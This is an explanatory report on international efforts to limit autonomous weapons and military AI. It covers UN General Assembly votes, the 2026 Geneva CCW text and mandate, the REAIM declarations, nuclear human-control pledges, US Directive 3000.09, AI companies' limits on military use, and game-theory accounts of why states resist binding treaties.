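China has abstained each year. In The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China says it favours a legally binding agreement once conditions are ripe, but does not say when that would be. It has been more willing to support texts on military AI in general. In 2025 it voted in committee for paragraphs that Russia had criticised for dwelling on risks, including one on which the United States abstained.

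India has moved in the opposite direction from the United States. In 2023 it voted against the resolution and was the only country to vote against the list of harms. It abstained in 2024, then voted for the resolution in committee in 2025, but abstained on the paragraph calling for a multilateral approach and the one about future negotiations. On the military AI text, it objected to any mention of human rights law, which it says does not bind armies in armed conflict. India now seems willing to support a statement of concern but not to join talks about what should follow from it.

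### From naming a risk to wanting a treaty

A government can acknowledge a risk without accepting that people must keep control of weapons. It can also accept human control without wanting new rules, or want new rules without wanting a binding treaty. Reports that "most countries want to regulate killer robots" often don't distinguish between these positions.

The best measure of how many governments are willing to name the risks is the 2025 plenary vote on the paragraph listing the harms, in which 149 voted for, none voted against and eight abstained. Another 36 members did not vote on the paragraph, but some of them voted for the whole resolution, so the number willing to name the risks is probably higher than 149.

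Governments that acknowledge a need for human control are harder to count. In resolution 80/57, governments stress "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", and none asked for a separate vote on those words. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase is easy to accept because it leaves open what the person must do. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts who finished the latest round of Geneva talks in September 2026 agreed on a firmer statement, that human control and judgment are needed to comply with the law. Those talks work by consensus, so Russia and the United States could have blocked the statement but did not. On 22 October, 50 countries including France called it urgent to establish human control over the use of force.

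Almost all governments seem to accept some form of human control, but they haven't agreed on what it requires. Fewer seem to agree when the demand is more specific, as in the vote on nuclear command, which received 118 votes, though that result also reflects the dispute about nuclear disarmament.

The most useful measure of support for new rules is the vote on one paragraph of the 2025 resolution, which calls on the parties to the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In the plenary, 138 governments voted for the paragraph, 26 fewer than voted for the whole resolution. Five voted against it and 14 abstained. Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania were among those that abstained on the paragraph in committee but voted for the resolution. By October 2026, 163 governments were prepared to vote for a text that news agencies described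 as a call to negotiate rules.

Even that doesn't amount to support for a treaty, because rules can be voluntary. The United States voted against the October resolution, but earlier that month it had proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding agreement, so it accepts the idea of some new international rules. China abstained, though it says it would eventually accept binding rules. A country's vote on the resolution therefore doesn't show where it stands on a treaty.

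António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has pressed for binding rules on autonomous weapons for years. In 2023, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to ban them by 2026. On 16 November 2026, six weeks before the deadline, he repeated his call for a binding agreement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

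Several counts of treaty supporters are in circulation, and they measure different things:

- **42 states** said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text in Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).
- **76 states** had expressed support for opening negotiations on a binding agreement by September 2026. Human Rights Watch notes that 70 of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.
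- **About 100 states** backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight around the time of the November 2026 conference, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).
- **About 130 states** support a binding treaty by the campaigners' broadest count.

The campaigners count about 130 governments from public statements, including declarations that regional groups make for all their members. In early September 2026, Brazil called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did the same for the African countries, 54 of which are UN members. These two speeches could account for as many as 101 governments, or fewer if some African countries were also among Brazil's 47.

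Counting group declarations is reasonable, since diplomats usually have to agree on them and any member could object. But a government that lets a regional statement pass may not have thought much about the subject, and may not send anyone to the negotiations. The figure of 76 is a better indication of how many governments are ready to start work, and 130 of how many would have no objection in principle.

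### What a vote proves

General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so a government can vote for one and still buy autonomous weapons without breaking any promise. Many of the supporters also have little to lose. Austria and 30 other states sponsored the 2025 resolution. None has nuclear weapons, and a few, such as Costa Rica and Liechtenstein, have no army.

The December 2024 resolution received 166 votes in favor, but fewer governments take part when participation requires more effort. Guterres asked governments for their views for his 2024 report on autonomous weapons, and received 58 submissions from a little over 73 countries. In May 2025, 96 states attended informal talks on the subject in New York. Small foreign ministries have few disarmament experts, so governments that don't take part may still care about the problem. But the lower numbers suggest that many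 governments have done little about it beyond voting.

However, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, all of them nuclear-armed, voted for the 2025 resolution in committee. So did Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have large arms industries. Their support suggests that countries with advanced weapons are worried too.

Loyalty to allies explains some votes better than any opinion about weapons. In 2023 Mali and Niger joined Russia in opposing the resolution, at a time when their military governments were moving closer to Moscow. Both voted for the 2025 resolution in committee. Burundi abstained on it in committee, then voted against it in the plenary less than a month later. A new military need for autonomous weapons is unlikely to explain that change. Votes against the resolutions therefore need to be interpreted as carefully as votes in favor.

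Governments can also vote for the same resolution for different reasons. In 2025 Britain spoke for 15 countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Poland, and said that negotiations on autonomous weapons must take place under the CCW and must not assume any particular outcome. Thirteen of the 15 then voted for the resolution in committee. They were therefore supporting more talks rather than a binding treaty, though some may later want one.

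Some of the 167 states that voted for the resolution on military AI wanted a much stronger text. Mexico's delegate said that technology should serve human development and not make "the military machinery more efficient", and regretted the resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt's delegate objected to treating the opportunities of military AI as equal to its dangers. India also voted for the resolution, but wanted less law in it.

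The votes are good evidence that few governments will deny the dangers in public. That matters for diplomacy, because a government that has accepted the list of harms can't easily claim later that it wasn't warned. The votes are much weaker evidence of what governments would give up. The countries with the most advanced programmes mostly voted against or abstained, and a limit they ignored would leave most of the danger in place.

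In the best-known public survey on autonomous weapons, which Ipsos carried out in 28 countries around the end of 2020 for campaigners against them, about six in ten people opposed their use in war. But the survey came before the full-scale war in Ukraine made AI-guided drones familiar, and people may answer differently if they believe an enemy already has such weapons. Without newer surveys that ask about that situation, it is hard to know how much pressure voters would put on a government that refused to accept limits.

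## What limits on military AI have states accepted?

No government has accepted a new treaty obligation aimed at military AI. Governments have agreed on a non-binding text in Geneva, signed voluntary declarations, promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and written rules for their own armed forces. Some AI companies also restrict military use of their products.

A useful limit forbids something an army might want to do, binds those who would do it, and lets others detect violations. The table shows how well the main measures meet these three criteria, with the existing law of armed conflict for comparison. REAIM is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

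| Measure | What does it forbid? | Whom does it bind? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law of armed conflict | Attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, with any weapon | Everyone who fights | Partly, after an attack |
| Geneva text, September 2026 | Little that existing law allows | Nobody | No |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Nothing | Governments, but only to keep working until 2028 | Yes, by watching the talks |
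| REAIM documents | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| US-led Political Declaration | Nothing specific | Nobody | No |
| Nuclear pledges | Launch without a human decision | Nobody in law | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Most autonomous weapons that have not passed a senior review | The Pentagon, which can waive or rewrite it | Partly, by Congress |
| Company limits | Some uses of a company's products | Customers, by contract | Partly, by the company |

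The strongest limits that states have accepted come from existing law. An army that sends an autonomous weapon to attack a crowded market commits a crime, just as it would if it sent a bomber. Most states have also joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. They don't have to publish the result, though, and the United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not joined. States are debating in Geneva whether machines that choose targets need their own rules.

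### Nine years to a first draft

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. They held informal meetings for three years before setting up a formal group of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Hardly any government would dispute these principles, and neither bans a particular weapon.

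In November 2023 the parties to the convention gave the group a more definite task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so the experts had to draft the contents of an agreement without knowing whether it would bind states. They met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

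Much of the argument was over single words in the definition. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a dispute over whether it should cover only "lethal" weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word. Most other governments wanted to drop it, because keeping it might exempt weapons that only injure people or wreck buildings. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and warned that leaving out "identify" could bring in ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand and others replied that a weapon can't select a target without identifying it, so the extra word would only narrow the definition.

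A deeper disagreement was about human control. The chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most governments liked the phrase. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that existing law already requires such control, at least implicitly. The United States considered it good guidance for obeying the law but not a legal requirement. On the first view, using a weapon without human control is already illegal, while on the US view an army could try to meet its legal duties in another way, such as by showing that the weapon makes very few mistakes.

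### The text of September 2026

The group's last session began on 31 August 2026. Three days later the chair circulated a new draft, having removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. According to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut, and Switzerland called what was left the minimum needed to move forward.

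American and Russian delegates then spent about 15 hours amending the draft and also removed a requirement that a person verify military targets identified by AI before a strike, the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reports. On the final evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. That is probably why he dates the agreement to Friday 4 September, although the experts finished in the early hours of the 5th. All 128 parties accepted the text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

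An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a UN transcript, the chair put on record shortly before the final agreement that the group understood its definition to depend on what a weapon can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function.

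Under this reading, a manufacturer can't escape the definition by calling a drone's autonomous mode a backup. If the Turkish Kargu-2 can find and attack targets alone, it counts even when an operator is flying it. The Phalanx gun on American warships would seem to count too, though most weapons that fit the definition would remain legal.

The definition leaves out weapons that attack a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. The chair's example was a particular enemy formation that the attackers have identified. If people choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon identifies which objects in the area belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous. The definition therefore covers a Ukrainian drone that searches for matches to stored pictures, but not one that uses target lock. American policy makes nearly the same distinction, which may have made the definition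 easier for the United States to accept.

The final text restricts systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch. The July draft gives a clearer idea of what this means. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it contained a ban on using an autonomous weapon if the attacker can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Such an attack would already be illegal because it is indiscriminate. Stating the ban explicitly could help a military lawyer who wants to stop a bad weapon, but it would restrict an army that already obeys the law very little.

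The Red Cross wanted two further rules that would have gone beyond existing law. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because software is likely to misjudge soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would have allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These remain military objects, whereas a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, and it may be carrying commuters again by the time a drone finds it. This second rule had appeared in earlier drafts, but neither was in the July version, and the September changes mostly weakened the text further.

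**Human control.** The experts agreed that human control and judgment are needed to comply with the law, and specified how people should exercise them. Some governments then interpreted this requirement loosely. Turkey's delegate said that control need not be direct or constant, and that a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has approved beforehand. She added that Turkey understood the word "must" in the text to refer only to duties each state already has. Russia's delegate told a later meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An officer who picks an area and a type of target, launches a drone and then leaves it unsupervised could claim to satisfy both governments.

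The final version also omits earlier references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards why a weapon did what it did, which would help investigators in cases like the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia. The chair said the text still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This requirement is sensible but mostly concerns what people know before an attack.

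Even the agreed parts bind nobody. The experts only recommended that governments endorse them, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

### What governments agreed in November

The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was due to make the next decision. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating rules and finish a binding treaty within a year, but they did not get the required consent of all 128 parties.

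Governments disagreed largely over which verb the mandate should use. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The agreed mandate instead asks governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog post that takes the wording from The Guardian. Diplomats who negotiate usually expect to reach an agreement, but they can elaborate a text for years without promising that anyone will sign it.

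The experts now have until 2028 to complete a draft of the instrument. They must also recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Governments have not promised to adopt the draft or the recommendations, and any one government could still block both.

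Russia led the opposition, and diplomats accused its delegation of deliberately obstructing the talks. They said the United States had looked for a compromise, though it also avoided committing to a binding treaty. These accounts come from Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells The Guardian's report. The article names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one. Africanews also lists Israel among the opponents of regulation.

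Russia was therefore not the only obstacle. In 2025, France and Germany had been among the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate, but that declaration didn't specify whether the result should be binding. Even if Russia had given way, the seven countries would still have had to persuade several rich democracies that make advanced weapons.

Thöni called the outcome a "significant achievement" because, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties had agreed to start work on an international instrument. He expects the experts to clarify which weapons existing law forbids and which lawful ones governments can regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen positively or negatively. She said the possibility of a binding treaty "is still open".

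Campaigners saw the agreement to extend talks as a "watered-down mandate". According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months when they want one. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

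The wording supports both readings. The talks have moved forward, since governments asked for "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and for the instrument itself, along with advice on its legal status, in 2026. But the new mandate does not settle whether the rules will bind governments, the question that most divided them, and it keeps the procedure that allowed a few of them to cut the September text.

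### Three summits and a declaration

Military AI includes more than autonomous weapons. Software such as Lavender or Maven falls outside the Geneva definition as long as a person chooses each target. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits in 2023 to discuss all military uses of AI, and each summit has produced a voluntary document.

| Summit | Document | Governments endorsing it | United States | China |
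|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 on a later Spanish list | No | No |

In The Hague, governments mostly agreed to continue discussions, write national strategies and keep in mind that people are responsible for what AI does. The Seoul document was more specific. Its supporters backed legal reviews and appropriate human involvement, and said people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, governments expanded the list to 20 principles, which cover clear chains of command, risk assessments, realistic testing and training. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, as far as national security allows.

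China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, stopped endorsing the documents as they became more detailed. China sent delegates to Seoul but did not endorse the result, and in 2026 neither country endorsed the third document. Of the 85 governments attending that year, 35 endorsed it at first, and ten more had joined by the time Spain published its list. That was still about 15 fewer than had supported the first document.

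None of these documents forbids any weapon or any use of software. A government that endorsed all three could have run Israel's targeting campaign in Gaza or America's in Iran and argued that it had followed every principle, as long as it could show that a human was responsible and that staff had tested the software and received training. The summits have probably been more useful for exchanging methods than for setting limits. Officers writing their army's first rules on AI can borrow from countries that already have some.

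The United States launched its own text at the first summit, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and revised it later in 2023. States that endorse it promise to use military AI lawfully, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

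The first version included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which the revised version left out. Most of what remained resembled existing Pentagon policy, so the United States was asking others to adopt practices it already claimed to follow. This could still do some good, because an ally that learns to test its software properly is less likely to hit the wrong building or start a clash by accident.

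The declaration now lacks an active sponsor. The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from it, but has turned against most international work of this kind. The United States did not attend when UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The other endorsers can still follow the declaration, but no government has to report whether it does.

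### Promises about nuclear weapons

The clearest prohibition any nuclear power has accepted concerns the decision to launch. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and advice, where the three governments can still use AI but must keep people involved.

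President Biden and President Xi made a narrower statement when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so jointly with the United States, and the two countries' leaders rarely make joint statements about nuclear weapons. But the statement covers only the decision itself, so it would allow an AI system to write the warning, rank the options and draft the order, as long as a person approves the launch.

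These promises seem to have survived, though without becoming much firmer. The month after the Lima meeting, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. None of the three Western governments is known to have renounced the 2022 promise, though all three voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have turned the Lima sentence into detailed rules. During the Geneva conference in November 2026, American delegates said that President Trump and President Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. This suggests that the two governments are still talking about the subject, but it does not commit them to anything new.

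Russia joined neither promise. Outsiders can't verify either one, because inspectors would need to see the software and procedures that nuclear powers guard most closely. The promises are believable mainly because keeping them is in leaders' own interest, since few presidents want a machine that could start a nuclear war without their approval.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and was revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. Suppose a company offers the US Army a drone that searches an area for air-defence launchers and attacks any it finds. The senior officials responsible for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development begins. Senior officials must review the drone again before the Army can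 field it.

In these reviews, the Army has to show that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The drone must attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions. Engineers have to test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it, so a drone that worked only on a clear day at a test range should fail. Lawyers must also check that it is legal.

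However, the directive does not forbid any class of weapon, so the Army could seek approval for a machine that seeks out and attacks people. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, such as the Phalanx, and homing weapons that attack only targets selected by a person. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, so the review would not have applied to the list that included the school in Minab.

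American officers have to follow the directive, so it is stronger than any declaration. But a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and the reviews are not public. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. This lets some legislators check what the Pentagon is doing, though much of what they learn will probably stay secret.

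The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasises speed and removing obstacles, and in June President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The update could make the rules clearer for officers, but it could also shorten the reviews or exempt more weapons from them.

Most other governments have less detailed policies. Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase ministers can interpret broadly. China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but described them as lethal machines that run without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond what people expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, and banning it would not affect any known Chinese programme.

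Binding rules on AI have generally exempted the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence. Apart from export controls and the law of war, a European company therefore faces stricter legal duties when selling software that sorts job applications than when selling military targeting software.

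### When the supplier says no

Armies now buy some of their most capable AI from companies that also sell it to the public. Those companies can refuse certain uses, but some have loosened their restrictions. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, but still forbade using its products to develop weapons.

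In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was already using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might prove essential to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them. He also supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

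The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but insisted on a contract that allowed every lawful use. Officials argued that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights. The argument has some merit, since voters can't remove a chief executive. But a supplier that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose is ordinarily expected to say so, and "lawful" is a weak limit where no law specifically governs autonomous weapons.

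Anthropic refused to give in by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February. That day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign enemy might exploit. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces kept using Claude in Maven.

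Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. Both rulings were interim, and neither decided whether a supplier may limit how an army uses its software.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It also ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published prohibits this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, so the contract could allow the models to direct weapons that strike without that approval. OpenAI's decision to provide its models only through the cloud may be the stronger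 limit, because a drone with a jammed radio can't use a model that runs in a distant data centre.

Anthropic showed that a company can refuse an army, though it suffered considerably for doing so. Its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could turn to competitors and many drones need only small recognition programs that dozens of firms can write. Companies have even less influence once they publish a model's weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, with exceptions for the United States and some of its allies, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on Llama.

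## Why has shared concern not produced binding limits?

At the military AI summit in A Coruña in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries carry on (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The same reasoning could explain why governments agreed in November to keep talking until 2028 without promising a treaty.

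In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether military AI fits this description depends largely on how much a country would gain by arming while its rival held back.

### Temptation or doubt?

Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons ("arm") or not ("restrain"). The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice. Nobody has measured such payoffs for real states.

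| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government arms** | 5 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the government gets 5 by arming and 4 by holding back. If the rival arms, it gets 2 by arming and 0 by holding back. Each government does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get 2, although both would have got 4 if both had held back. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each government would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

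Suppose instead that arming alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the rival would copy the weapons within months or because the weapons are less useful than they look. Militaries have sometimes decided they could do without autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) cites a Pentagon advisory board as saying that the United States developed such weapons in the 1980s but no longer has any. The usual example is an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which could search for ships beyond the horizon. The Navy retired it in the 1990s, probably in part because officers feared it would hit the wrong ship.

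If arming while the rival holds back has a payoff of 3, a government that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because mutual restraint has a payoff of 4. A government that expects its rival to arm should still arm. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, for arming. Restraint is therefore at least as good a choice once *p* reaches two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too.

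In an assurance game, a voluntary code can help if it leads each government to trust the other more. Inviting foreign officers to watch tests or publishing the rules for approving a weapon can help in the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, these measures achieve almost nothing, and an agreement needs a way to detect and punish cheating.

It is also harder for a government to be confident of restraint when it has several rivals. If it faces three, and its own restraint fails when any one of them arms, it needs a two-thirds chance that all three will hold back. It must be about 87 percent sure of each, assuming they decide independently.

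### The chance of catching a cheat

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a government that arms alone gets 5. If its restrained rival has a probability *d* of detecting this, and responds by arming so that both get 2, cheating yields an average of 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. Once *d* reaches one third, this is no better than the 4 that each gets from mutual restraint, so restraint can hold even if inspectors miss two thirds of cheats.

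Mutual restraint *can* hold at that point, but it may not. Two governments that expect each other to arm will still arm, so they need some trust as well as detection. The required level of trust falls quickly as detection improves. With a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, a government needs to think its rival at least two-thirds likely to restrain, and with an 80 percent chance, only about 22 percent likely. (The general formula is 2(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*).)

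The calculation assumes that the victim can catch up in time, but a government that discovers the cheating only when the swarm arrives cannot. Cheating may also take only a change of code, so *d* could be low unless governments find good ways to verify compliance.

Better detection also achieves nothing if one government prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. Suppose it expects to win the competition and values mutual arming at 4.5 instead of 2. Cheating then yields 5 − 0.5*d*, which never falls below 4.5, so the government would not accept the 4 from mutual restraint even with perfect inspections. Game theorists call this deadlock. It looks much like a prisoner's dilemma from outside, because the government refuses to sign in both cases.

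Brekelmans's explanation, the prisoner's dilemma, fits the A Coruña document poorly, because an army gives up little by accepting principles such as testing its software. Several people at the summit told Reuters that some countries hesitated because they were uncertain about relations between the United States and Europe. The prisoner's dilemma better explains why governments refuse a treaty that would take weapons away from them.

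### What the objectors say

The United States set out its case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, quoted in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that nobody has established that the weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. It also argued that autonomy, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians, so hampering "responsible innovation" would defeat the purpose of the convention. It preferred voluntary rules because governments can adopt and update them faster than a treaty, and because a treaty would create separate law for the countries that ratified it.

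The point about civilians may be right, but no army has published the comparison that would show it. The point about speed is hard to reconcile with the American request for five years to write voluntary rules, when seven other countries wanted to finish a binding treaty in one. Voluntary rules also apply only to the governments that endorse them, so they divide countries much as a treaty would.

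An older American objection seems closer to Brekelmans's. According to Breaking Defense's (2023) summary, the State Department under President Biden worried that a treaty would hobble the countries that complied with it. It feared getting the 0 in the table. But the Trump administration also wants to dominate AI, and Klare reports that in 2025 its diplomats objected to "centralized control over a critical technology". A government that expects to dominate may not want mutual restraint even if everyone complies. Both motives seem to shape American policy, and the public statements don't show which matters more.

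Russia is more openly content with the weapons. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare for the review conference, its delegate again rejected new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm in war, according to a UN transcript. In its general statement, Russia asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' legitimate defence interests. It also complained that some countries and campaigners justify bans with humanitarian concerns that are "very often invented", according to the transcript. If Russia means this, the situation is closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, because Russia doesn't think a world without these weapons would be better. It may also be saying this to avoid limits that would be inconvenient during its war in Ukraine.

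India stresses military need. Its ambassador praised the convention for balancing military necessity with humanitarian imperatives, and said that countries live in "differing security realities". He did not want rules that stigmatise new technologies or impede legitimate research. India also praised the convention's 1996 protocol on landmines, which it said takes account of the defence needs of countries with long borders. The protocol restricts mines without banning them, and India says it has stopped making anti-personnel mines that detectors can't find. India might therefore accept technical requirements for autonomous weapons, though probably not a ban on using them against people.

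Israel gave hardly any reasons at the September meeting. Its delegate stressed that the experts' text did not prejudge what kind of agreement should follow, and called the convention the most appropriate forum for further discussion.

All four governments want to keep the subject in that forum. The usual reason, which Japan and South Korea also give, is that it includes the major military powers along with lawyers and technical experts. Russia said that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. These points are reasonable, since a treaty written without the countries that build the weapons could easily be unworkable. But the forum also gives each of the four a veto, which is another reason for them to prefer it.

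Russia, the United States, India and Israel have been the main objectors for years. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch held them primarily responsible when an earlier review conference failed to open treaty negotiations in December 2021. Joe Biden was president then, and the United States was already proposing a voluntary code of conduct. Trump's policies have made the US refusal firmer, but they can't be the main reason for it because it began before he returned to office.

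### Arguments about definitions

For most of a decade, governments could also say that they couldn't regulate what they had not defined. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the experts as arguing repeatedly over the word "lethal" without making progress. India, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that wanted to keep the word because it was part of the group's mandate. France wanted a broad definition, and several delegations pointed out that including a weapon in the definition would not ban it.

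The dispute over definitions had some substance. A government can't judge what it would have to give up under a treaty until it knows whether the treaty covers its air defences, and a narrow definition lets it accept strict rules while keeping every weapon it has. But the experts agreed on a definition in September 2026, and the American delegate praised it as flexible and clear. Two months later the United States still opposed a binding treaty. It now raised other unfinished questions, such as exactly how existing law applies to these weapons and when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. If definitions had been the main obstacle, the September agreement should have changed more votes.

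### China's position

China has often sounded more willing to accept a treaty than the United States or Russia. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries calling for new law, with the note "on use only". At the September 2026 meeting, China's delegate again supported new rules for emerging technologies and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The ban China supports could be narrow. In 2022, China described unacceptable weapons as combining several extreme features, such as being impossible to stop and evolving in unexpected ways. If a weapon must have all of these features to be illegal, adding an off switch or freezing its software before launch would make it legal. The ban would not cover a drone that searches a town for anything resembling a truck if its operators could recall it, or a swarm that picks its own targets within an area that an officer has chosen.

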